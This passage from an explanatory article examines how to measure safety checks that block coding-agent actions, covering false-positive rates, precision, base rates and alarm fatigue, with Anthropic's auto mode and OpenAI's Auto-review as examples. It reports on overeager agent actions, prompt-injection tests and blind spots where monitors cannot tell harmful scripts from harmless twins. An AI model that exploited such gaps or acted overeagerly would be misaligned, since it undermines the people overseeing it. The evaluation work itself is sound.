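Both measures are calculated only from harmless actions, so a check that never blocks has a specificity of 100%. Neither depends on the base rate, provided the harmless actions stay the same. When dangerous actions are rare, a team can find an upper bound on the false-positive rate without labeling anything. The pipeline in the running example blocks about 483 of 100,000 actions. Even if every block were wrong, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.48%.

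### Two meanings of "false alarm rate"

Of those 483 blocked actions, about 400 are harmless, so 83% of the pipeline's blocks are wrong even though its false-positive rate is only 0.4%. The false-positive rate is the 400 mistakes divided by the 99,900 harmless actions, whereas the 83% is the same 400 divided by the 483 blocks. Statisticians call this second figure the false discovery rate, and it equals 1 minus precision.

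Many people use "false-positive rate" or "false alarm rate" for both the share of alarms that are wrong and the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm. Meteorologists try to call the first the false alarm *ratio* and the second the false alarm *rate*. Finley's false alarm ratio was 72%, because 72 of his 100 tornado forecasts were wrong. His false alarm rate was 2.6%, because he forecast a tornado on 72 of the 2,752 occasions without one. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects an earlier paper in which the same researchers had used the wrong name. They also checked 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals that used the terms and found that 10 departed from the accepted definitions. They advised stating how each figure is calculated.

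Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed and interviewed staff who monitor company networks for attacks. The 99% in the title makes sense only as a share of alarms, because a tool with a false-positive rate of 99% would raise an alarm over nearly every harmless event on the network.

The same test can show both a low false-positive rate and a high share of false alarms. *SkillGate* (2026) compares detectors for malicious skill files (skill files give a coding agent instructions for particular kinds of task). One detector flagged 11 of 1,500 benign files, a false-positive rate of 0.73%. But it flagged only 38 files in all, so 29% of its alarms were false. A developer who mistook the 0.73% for the share of false alarms would trust each alarm far too much.

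### Small rates in long sessions

A false-positive rate of 0.4% means one wrong block in every 250 harmless actions. Whether anyone notices depends on how many actions the agent takes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in a session with *n* checked harmless actions is

1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

For 200 actions at 0.4%, that is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%.

| Checked harmless actions | Expected wrong blocks, full pipeline | Chance of at least one | Expected wrong blocks, filter alone | Chance of at least one |
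|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08 | 8% | 1.7 | 83% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% | 4.3 | 99% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% | 17 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% | 85 | over 99.9% |

The pipeline would need a false-positive rate of about 0.026%, a sixteenth of the published rate, to keep the chance of blocking at least one harmless action in a 200-action session down to 5%.

False positives, like misses, are probably not independent of one another. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents under strict security policies that deny certain operations outright. Five of 88 tasks produced half of all the blocked actions, while 14 tasks produced none. Runs that hit the ban on outgoing network traffic averaged 10.5 such denials each. These denials came from fixed rules, so they aren't classifier errors, but they show how unevenly blocks can be distributed.

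If the pipeline's wrong blocks always came in runs of ten, only about 8% of 200-action sessions would contain any, and each of those sessions would have ten.

Published data on whole sessions is scarce. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer story on Anthropic's site, reports that auto mode denied at least one action in roughly 10% of one team's sessions at the software company Gusto. If false positives occurred independently at the launch rate, sessions of about 26 checked actions would produce that figure. The team's sessions may be that short, blocks may cluster in certain sessions, or the classifier may have improved since launch. The story doesn't include the action counts needed to distinguish these explanations.

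Vorwerck takes the 10% figure as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't hold up legitimate tasks. The figure can't show this because it counts correct and wrong blocks together. It would still be 10% if every blocked action had been harmless.

### What follows a wrong block

In auto mode, the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrong block. Anthropic says a 0.4% false-positive rate would be a serious usability problem if every false positive ended the session. An agent with 200 harmless actions to take would then finish only 45% of the time, and one with 1,000 about 2% of the time.

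When an agent runs from a script with nobody to ask, auto mode terminates it after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so a few minor errors can still end the whole run. The loss is greatest for someone who leaves an agent running overnight and finds in the morning that it stopped at 11 p.m. With independent errors at a rate of 0.4%, three wrong blocks in a row would occur in about one 200-action session in 80,000, but with clustered errors this could happen much more often. The filter alone would average 17 wrong blocks in a 200-action session, close to the limit of twenty.

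OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable check called Auto-review. According to its documentation (OpenAI's *Auto-review*), when the reviewer denies an action, the agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Codex aborts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks the retry too.

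Some tools only warn about a suspicious item, so their false alarms do less harm than wrongly blocking the item would. *SkillGate* therefore also reports a "block-grade" false-positive rate, which counts only the benign files that a tool rates as high or critical severity. A policy that acts on severity would block those files.

Over time, wrong blocks also make people stop trusting the check. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target. A new malware detector raised the alarm, one security centre passed it on, and a second centre ignored it. Target's staff had also switched off the detector's ability to delete malicious files automatically. The researchers explain that most security centres avoid such automatic responses because so many alarms are false.

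Coding agents show a similar pattern with permission requests, which repeatedly interrupt users over harmless actions. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. Suppose a quarter of users disabled auto mode because it wrongly blocked harmless actions, and their agents attempted as many dangerous actions as anyone else's. The classifier would catch none of those users' dangerous actions, so recall across all users would fall from 83% to about 62% even though the classifier itself had not changed.

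### Auto-review and the choice of denominator

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can only read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. Any action beyond these requires approval. Auto-review sends the approval request to a second Codex agent, which considers the user's intent, the security policy and the action's likely impact.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) illustrates OpenAI's evaluation with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

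| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of reviewed actions | 713 / 720 | 99.0% |
| Approval of all actions | 9,993 / 10,000 | 99.93% |
| Denial of reviewed actions | 7 / 720 | 0.97% |
| Denial of all actions | 7 / 10,000 | 0.07% |
| Stops for the user among all actions | 3 / 10,000 | 0.03% |

(The evaluation itself reports 99.1% for reviewed actions. The snapshot's round numbers explain the small difference.)

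The seven denials make up 0.97% of the smaller total and 0.07% of the larger. The larger total is the right one for estimating how often a user's work will be interrupted. Manual approval would have stopped the agent at all 720 requests, whereas Auto-review stopped it three times, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim of roughly 200 times fewer stops.

The total of 10,000 actions is nearly useless for judging the reviewer, because the sandbox lets 9,280 of them through without review. Even if the reviewer denied the other 720, 92.8% of actions would still be approved.

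Even that figure depends on which actions the sandbox allows without review. OpenAI advises users to add narrow rules for routine safe commands so that fewer of them need review. Suppose such rules removed 360 of the 713 approved requests. The reviewer would still make seven denials, but out of 360 requests instead of 720, so its denial rate would double to 1.9% without any extra interruptions for users. Anthropic's 0.4% may likewise understate the rate for actions its classifier judges, because the 10,000 tool calls may include actions that skip the classifier.

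The false-positive rate can't be calculated from the table, because the snapshot doesn't show which of the seven denied actions were harmless. In a sample of internal sessions from March 2026, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. If every one of them was harmless, the reviewer's false-positive rate was 0.9%. But people also approve dangerous requests, so some of the denials may have been correct.

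Codex sends only about 7% of its actions to the reviewer, the ones that need extra permissions. Anthropic gives no equivalent share for Claude Code, so comparing this 0.9% with Anthropic's 0.4% doesn't show that Auto-review blocks twice as much harmless work.

The evaluation's recall figures come from separate tests, and each is a percentage of the cases in its own test. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, where an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads.

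The 99.3% recall covers only three kinds of attack: running code from elsewhere, stealing secrets and uploading data. According to a footnote, recall drops to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. The share of missed attacks rises fourteenfold, from 0.7% to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the labels were too strict, but readers who see only the 99.3% won't know that recall depends on whether these cases count as attacks.

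The third result, 96.1% on the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, counts whole runs. The reviewer succeeds if it would reject any action in the run, so a long run gives it many chances. Counting false positives by run would also make their rate much higher. At 0.9% per request, a harmless run with 50 reviewed requests would have about a 36% chance of containing a denial. OpenAI published no figure for harmless runs.

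All three recall figures exclude dangerous actions inside the sandbox, which are never sent to the reviewer. *Shall We Approve?* leaves Codex out of its comparison because most of the harm in its tests happens inside the workspace, where Codex's default settings require no review. The April figures are also for an older version of Auto-review, since OpenAI released a new one in the summer.

### Harmless actions that look dangerous

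Real traffic consists mostly of easy cases, such as running a project's tests. A check can have a very low false-positive rate on these cases and still fail to distinguish a dangerous action from a harmless one that looks the same. *Shall We Approve?*, published in October 2026, tests whether checks can make this distinction.

Each of its 102 dangerous tasks, in which an innocent-looking command destroys a protected file, has a harmless version. In one pair, the user asks the agent to deploy a project by running a script. Both versions of the script create the requested files, but the dangerous one also replaces part of the program's source code with a comment reading "removed". The request, the command and all the other files are identical. The researchers ran every script and confirmed that every dangerous version did damage and no harmless one did, so blocking a harmless script is always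 a false positive.

| System | Harmful commands blocked | Harmless twins blocked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 |
| Auto mode (substitute model) | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0 |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 14.7% | 15.7% | −1.0 |
| Caper | 84.3% | 1.0% | 83.3 |

The last column is Peirce's score, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points. TS-Guard, the checking model from *ToolSafe*, blocked nine harmful commands and nine harmless twins, so its recall and false-positive rate were both 8.8% and its score was zero. Blocking 8.8% of scripts at random would have done as well on average. An 8.8% false-positive rate might be acceptable for a model that detected dangerous scripts better than chance.

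The twins' rate also misses some of TS-Guard's blocking, because it counts only blocks of the command that runs the script. TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of all the commands it judged on this benchmark, and at least one command in 86.8% of the tasks. On SABER, the study's other benchmark, TS-Guard reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm only from 19.7% to 18.8%, a difference within the margin of error. The share the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% to 44.7%.

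The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 3.9% doesn't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use. It is still consistent with the general difficulty that no model can distinguish two identical inputs.

Caper does better because its approver, the model that makes the decision, receives a report of what the command did in the isolated copy of the workspace. The researchers also tested the approver with less information.

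| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The approver given predicted effects blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins, compared with one for the approver given observed effects. A developer who considered only harm would still choose predictions. Prediction was weakest when the script was a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read, and in those cases the approver blocked every harmless twin.

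Caper can undo a command inside the copy, but it can't recall data that has already left the machine, so the researchers disabled network access during the trial run. The rate of one twin in 102 is also based on a small count, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 5.3%.

The twins' rates also don't predict how often a check will block harmless actions in ordinary work. The spectrum effect applies to specificity as well as recall, and these twins are about as hard to classify as harmless actions can be. A check that blocks 61.8% of them might block very few ordinary actions. A developer who tests a check on both twins and ordinary actions can learn how often it will interrupt normal work and whether it can tell dangerous actions from similar harmless ones.

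A classifier can also get more information without running the command. Anthropic tested a version that saw only the agent's tool calls, not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of the versions tested, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more context about the workspace, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These details could reduce both missed dangerous actions and false positives, but Anthropic published no new false-positive rate.

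Clearer rules can also reduce false positives. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models on synthetic tool calls, first with general rules and then with examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells such checks. With the examples, one model's recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and its unnecessary interruptions fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 harmless actions. At 4.8%, a session with 200 such actions would still have nearly ten unnecessary interruptions.

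## Precision and the base rate: how often an alarm is right

Recall is the chance that an action with the reference label "dangerous" is blocked, and the false-positive rate is the same chance for an action labelled "harmless". In real use, a developer sees the block first and wants to know whether it was right. Precision, the share of blocked actions that are in fact dangerous, is the chance that it was.

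In the running example, the full pipeline blocks 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones, so its precision is 83 / 483, or about 17%. The filter alone blocks about 93 dangerous actions and 8,490 harmless ones, a precision of 1.1%.

The pipeline's precision and false-negative rate are both 17%, a coincidence that results from the assumed base rate. At a base rate of 1%, precision would be 68%, but the false-negative rate would still be 17%.

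A developer who chose a check by precision alone could also end up with a bad one. A check that blocked only a single, flagrantly dangerous command would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%. A check that blocks everything has a precision equal to the base rate, here 0.1%. Precision is undefined for a check that never blocks, because the calculation is zero divided by zero.

### From counts to Bayes' rule

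Out of *N* checked actions, a check blocks *N* × *p* × recall dangerous ones and *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR harmless ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and *N* cancels:

precision = *p* × recall / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

For the full pipeline this gives

0.00083 / (0.00083 + 0.003996) = 17.2%

The formula is a case of Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a block given danger into the probability of danger given a block:

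P(dangerous | blocked) = P(dangerous) × P(blocked | dangerous) / P(blocked)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(dangerous) is the base rate, P(blocked | dangerous) is recall, and P(blocked) is the share of all actions that the check blocks, about 0.48%.

The same rule is simpler in odds, which divide the chance that something is true by the chance that it isn't. The formula for 1 − precision has the same denominator as the one for precision, so dividing one by the other removes it:

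precision / (1 − precision) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × recall / FPR

The last fraction, which doctors call the positive likelihood ratio, is the factor by which a block raises the odds that an action is dangerous. For the full pipeline it is 0.83 / 0.004, or about 207. Before the check, the odds of danger are 1 to 999. After a block they are about 207 to 999, or roughly 1 to 4.8, which again gives a precision of 17%.

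The odds form also shows each stage's contribution separately. The filter's factor is 0.934 / 0.085, or about 11. Of the actions the filter flags, the second stage blocks about 89% of the dangerous ones and 4.7% of the harmless ones, a factor of about 19. The two factors multiply to the pipeline's 207, apart from rounding.

Because the factor is recall divided by FPR, small reductions in FPR have a large effect. If the pipeline caught every dangerous action, the factor would rise to 250 and precision to only 20%. If it kept its present recall but blocked half as many harmless actions, the factor would be 415 and precision 29%. To reach 90% precision at the assumed base rate and its present recall, it could block no more than about one harmless action in 10,800.

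### One check at four base rates

The next table uses the published error rates and changes only the assumed base rate. The counts are for the full pipeline checking 100,000 actions.

| Base rate (assumed) | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Precision, full pipeline | Precision, filter alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,300 | 360 | 96% | 55% |
| 1% | 830 | 396 | 68% | 10% |
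| 0.1% | 83 | 400 | 17% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 400 | 2% | 0.1% |

The check uses the same model and instructions in every row and would give the same verdict on any particular command. The number of harmless actions it blocks hardly changes, because nearly all actions are harmless in most rows. But the number of dangerous actions falls from 10,000 to 10, so its blocks are almost always correct in the first row and almost always false alarms in the last.

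Precision can therefore fall because the agent has improved. Suppose a team switches to a more careful agent that attempts a tenth as many dangerous actions. The pipeline's precision drops from 17% to 2%, although the pipeline works as well as before and fewer dangerous actions get through. Someone who monitored only precision might conclude that the pipeline had broken.

### Precision on a test set

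For the same reason, precision measured on a test set with many dangerous actions is a poor guide to precision in use. Anthropic's launch figures imply that the pipeline blocked 43 of the 52 real overeager actions and wrongly blocked about 40 of the 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Pooling those two sets would give a precision of 43 / 83, or 52%. Adding the 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, of which the pipeline blocked 943, would raise it to 96%, because those cases were all dangerous and could add true positives but no false positives. Anthropic did not report either percentage.

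With recall and the false-positive rate, a team can put its own base rate into the precision formula. If a developer has published only the precision and the mix of the test set, the odds form is enough:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

On a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless actions, the full pipeline would have a precision of 99.5%, or odds of about 207 to 1 that an alarm is right. The odds that an action is dangerous are 1 to 1 in that test set and 1 to 999 in the running example. Dividing 207 by 999 gives the odds that an alarm is right in the running example, about 0.21, which is a precision of 0.21 / 1.21, or 17%.

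As with accuracy, converting precision to a different base rate works only if the actions are otherwise like those in the test. Caper, which tries out commands in an isolated copy of the workspace, blocked 86 of 102 harmful scripts and one of their 102 harmless counterparts, a precision of 99%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8%. Caper may do much better on ordinary actions, which are usually easier to judge than the harmless counterparts.

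Estimating the base rate is a separate problem, but a team that already uses a check can skip it and measure precision directly by labeling the actions the check has blocked, or a random sample of them. In the running example, that means labeling at most 483 actions. Measuring recall the same way would mean searching the other 99,517 for the 17 dangerous ones that got through.

### The base-rate fallacy

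The check blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous actions, but it blocks 483 actions in total, so only about 17% of blocked actions are dangerous. A developer who reads that the check blocks 83% of dangerous actions may well assume that a blocked action is 83% likely to be dangerous. This confuses the share of dangerous actions that are blocked with the share of blocked actions that are dangerous. Psychologists call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how rare dangerous actions are.

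Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* introduces the fallacy with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of having the disease.

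His article, published in 2000, applied the same reasoning to software that watches computers for break-ins. He had no measured base rate, so he assumed one for a small site with a few dozen workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who probably had other duties. The site's computers log 1,000,000 records a day, and two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%, a fiftieth of the base rate in the running example.

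At that base rate, even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, precision would fall only a little, to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rose to one in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even with perfect recall. (Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so the officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones.)

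Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. He compared his requirement with published tests. Detectors that flag anything unusual had false-positive rates several orders of magnitude too high. Some detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement, though he doubted that the tests had included enough unfamiliar harmless traffic to challenge them. A year earlier, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he had doubted that even pattern-based detectors could meet it.

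He also looked at how often the absence of an alarm is correct. Intrusions are so rare that it is correct more than 99.99% of the time. This is little reassurance, because a detector that was switched off would be correct almost as often, 99.998% of the time.

Auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4% is 400 times Axelsson's limit, and at his base rate its precision would be about 0.4%. His limit doesn't apply directly to coding agents, because it assumes a particular base rate for log records and a single officer who has to investigate every alarm. Auto mode sends its alarm to the agent first, and the agent usually tries something else.

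### Counts instead of percentages

People make fewer of these mistakes when they see counts instead of percentages. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses the example of breast-cancer screening, where 1% of the women have cancer and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Few people can work out from these percentages that a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. In an earlier study the paper cites, 95 out of 100 physicians estimated the chance at between 70% and 80%, close to the test's recall.

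The same facts, stated as counts, are that 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. Counts like these, which keep the ill and the healthy in their natural proportions, are called natural frequencies. They already include the base rate, so there is no need to multiply by it.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested the idea on 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. Each student solved 15 problems twice, in different versions a week apart. The versions gave either probabilities or counts. Longer versions gave the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate, while shorter ones gave only how many cases tested positive and how many both tested positive and had the condition. The students wrote down their working, and the researchers accepted an answer only if the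 number and the method were right.

| | Correct with probabilities | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Three pieces of information | 16% | 46% |
| Two pieces of information | 28% | 50% |

In the hardest version, which gave three probabilities, about 23% of the answers were the recall or a slight adjustment of it. This mistake, the base-rate fallacy, was more common than the right answer. Some students subtracted the false-positive rate from the recall, which gives Peirce's score. Across all versions, the most common mistake was to multiply the base rate by the recall and leave out the false positives. For the full pipeline this would give 0.083%, the share of all actions that are both dangerous and blocked.

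Percentages are hard to reason with even when they describe groups of people instead of single cases. In a second study, 15 students did no better with "1% of women" than with "a probability of 1%". Saying that a check blocks 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones creates the same difficulty. "Of 483 blocked actions, 83 were dangerous" is much easier to understand.

Later research supports the effect but suggests it is smaller. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that physicians who received counts gave the right answer 46% of the time. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) pooled twenty years of experiments in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* and found that 24% of answers were correct with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a survey of 342 students, found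 that the benefit went mainly to those who were good with numbers. Because most people in these experiments got the problem wrong even with natural frequencies, a developer who wants readers to know the precision should print it, along with the base rate it assumes.

### Is a check with low precision useless?

A check can be worth keeping even if about five in six of its blocks are wrong. In the running example, one in 1,000 actions is dangerous, but about one in six blocked actions is. A blocked action is also about 1,000 times as likely to be dangerous as an allowed one. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would find a dangerous one for about every six they read, compared with one per 1,000 if they read everything.

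The fast filter is a more extreme case, because almost 99% of its alarms are false. Anthropic could still build auto mode around it because an alarm only sends the action to the second stage, which then has to reason about roughly 8,600 actions instead of 100,000. So many false alarms would be intolerable if each one ended the session.

The precision a team should demand therefore depends on what the alarm triggers. A 17% chance that a command will destroy a database is a good reason to stop and look again, but a very poor reason to suspend the account of the engineer running the agent, since about 400 of 483 suspensions would be unjustified.

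*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security. Acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. The paper studies a compromise in which the response depends on a waiting time. Auto mode also has a graded response, since it calls a human after three blocks in a row.

By August 2026, Anthropic had added "hard denies" to auto mode for actions such as sending secrets to an outside server. The classifier should never approve these, even if the user asks, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. A wrong block here is more disruptive than an ordinary retry, so this category needs higher precision than the rest.

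A second check helps only if it adds information. If another check had the same error rates as the pipeline and made its mistakes independently, an action that both blocked would have about a 98% chance of being dangerous (odds of about 43 to 1). Running the same classifier again on the same transcript would add very little, because it would probably repeat its mistake. The user often has information the classifier lacks, such as whether "clean up old branches" included the remote ones.

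### How reviewers respond to false alarms

All of this assumes the person who gets an alarm takes it seriously. Axelsson believed his security officer would soon learn to ignore the detector, even if there were few enough alarms to investigate them all. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this, so he relied on research in places such as power stations and paper mills. From it, he judged that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

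Frequent false alarms can reduce operators' trust, slow their reactions and make them respond less often, according to research summarised in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. As the warnings became more prone to false alarms, the pilots followed them less and did better at the tracking task. *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* found that drivers who had experienced a false warning were slower to move over for the next emergency vehicle, and that one false warning had about the same effect as two.

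*Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015), a pilot study at a children's hospital, linked more alarms that needed no action with slower responses by nurses. A larger video study, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), found that fewer than 1% of alarms needed action and that nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond. Both studies were observational, and a nurse with other patients to look after may be right to respond last to alarms that rarely need action. A 2026 review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, included 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive ones and 4 a mixture. Some of these studies described staff ignoring alarms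 or turning them off.

Air traffic controllers are a clear exception. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data for 497 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false, close to the level at which Axelsson expected operators to give up. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to miss them. Driving experiments have had mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, and others in which the false-alarm rate made no difference.

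The controllers often acted before the alert sounded, so they were evidently watching the aircraft themselves rather than depending on the alarm. That may be why false alerts did so little harm. Someone supervising a coding agent is usually in a weaker position, because the agent may be working on files and servers that the person hasn't looked at for hours.

Most of Claude Code's permission requests also turn out to be needless, although they are not alarms. Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of these requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when they read what they are asked to approve. But plans also give people more to disagree with, and the comparison can't separate that from the effect of too many needless requests. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers didn't measure how people respond to the classifier's alarms, because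 the testers reviewed ordinary permission requests rather than actions that the classifier had blocked.

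## Relative reduction in false positives

When dangerous actions are rare, lowering the false-positive rate does far more for precision than raising recall, and developers often announce that they have lowered it. They usually give the fall as a percentage of the old rate, which is a relative reduction. An absolute reduction is the old rate minus the new one, in percentage points. Auto mode's second stage, which reconsiders the actions that the fast filter flags, lowers the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%:

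relative reduction = (8.5 − 0.4) / 8.5 = 95%

absolute reduction = 8.5 − 0.4 = 8.1 percentage points

The word "points" matters, because a rate of 8.5% that fell by 8.1 percent would still be 7.8%.

The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through, and both kinds of change apply to misses too.

| | Filter alone | Full pipeline | Absolute change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, real traffic | 8.5% | 0.4% | −8.1 points | −95% |
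| FNR, real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% | +10.4 points | +158% (2.6 times) |
| FNR, synthetic exfiltration | 1.8% | 5.7% | +3.9 points | +217% (3.2 times) |

The second stage more than tripled misses on exfiltration attempts, a larger relative increase than on overeager actions. But the absolute increase was larger for overeager actions, with about 10 more of every 100 let through, compared with about 4 more of every 100 exfiltration attempts. A team needs the absolute figures to estimate how much extra danger to expect.

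A relative change also depends on whether the writer reports a rate or its complement. The false-negative rate rose by 158%, which is the same change as an 11% fall in recall, from 93.4% to 83%. The false-positive rate fell by 95%, but specificity rose by only 9%. A developer could truthfully advertise "95% fewer wrong blocks for an 11% loss of recall", which sounds much better than "9% higher specificity for 158% more misses". In percentage points, a rate and its complement change by the same amount, here 8.1 for false positives and 10.4 for false negatives. Anthropic instead printed all the rates and said that the lower false-positive rate came "at the cost of some recall".

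### Wrong blocks avoided per extra miss

In the running example, the second stage avoids about 8,090 wrong blocks and adds about 10 misses (10.4 before rounding), or roughly 780 wrong blocks avoided for each extra miss. The general formula is

wrong blocks avoided per extra miss = (1 − *p*) × fall in FPR / (*p* × rise in FNR)

The result depends heavily on the base rate. It is about 780 at the assumed 0.1%, but would be 77 at 1% and about 7,800 at 0.01%. The relative reduction is 95% in all three cases, so a team can't use it to judge whether the exchange is worthwhile.

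The figure of 780 is also rough, because a rise of 10.4 points on a test set of 52 actions is only five or six actions. The result would be about 1,050 if the second stage had wrongly released four of the 52, and about 600 if it had released seven. With the rates from the synthetic exfiltration attempts, it would be about 2,100.

The size of the rise is also doubtful because Anthropic tuned the filter for high recall on the same set of real overeager actions that it used to measure the misses. The filter may therefore miss more than 6.6% of new overeager actions, in which case the second stage reduces recall by less than the table suggests. Anthropic also tried to recover some of the pipeline's misses by rewording the classifier's instructions about user consent, but found no change that did more good than harm.

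### Very different changes with the same percentage

A hypothetical check whose false-positive rate fell from 0.2% to 0.01% would also achieve a 95% reduction. Among the 99,900 harmless actions in the running example, its wrong blocks would fall from about 200 to 10, while auto mode's second stage reduces them from about 8,490 to 400. In a session with 200 harmless actions, auto mode's user would see wrong blocks fall from an average of 17 to fewer than one. The other check's user would have seen only one wrong block every two or three sessions even before the reduction.

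When starting rates differ, the less important improvement can have the larger relative reduction. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could hijack coding agents in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Without auto mode, 0.09% of the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, and with auto mode none did, a relative reduction of 100%. OpenAI's Auto-review reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, a relative reduction of 69%. But Auto-review prevented about 13 successful attacks in every 100 attempts, whereas auto mode prevented about one in every 1,100.

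These figures don't show that Auto-review is the better check. Auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own. The attacks may also have worked better against one company's models than the other's, since Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an older Claude model.

A 95% reduction in false positives isn't evidence that a check can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, because switching the check off would reduce false positives by 100%. A second stage that released 95.3% of flagged actions at random would match auto mode's reduction, but recall would fall from 93.4% to 4.4%. The real second stage blocks about 89% of the dangerous actions that reach it, but only the recall figures show this.

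A relative reduction in false positives is also less informative if nobody would have used the baseline. Anthropic instructed the filter to err on the side of blocking because a second stage would follow. Without that stage, it would presumably have tuned the filter to block less, so the 95% reduction is measured against a version of the filter that it would not have used alone.

### Different traffic and different amounts of testing

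Another of Anthropic's checks shows how much the result can depend on the traffic. Constitutional Classifiers monitor conversations with the company's chat models for content that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, the "constitution". They classify conversations instead of an agent's actions, but their error rates are calculated the same way.

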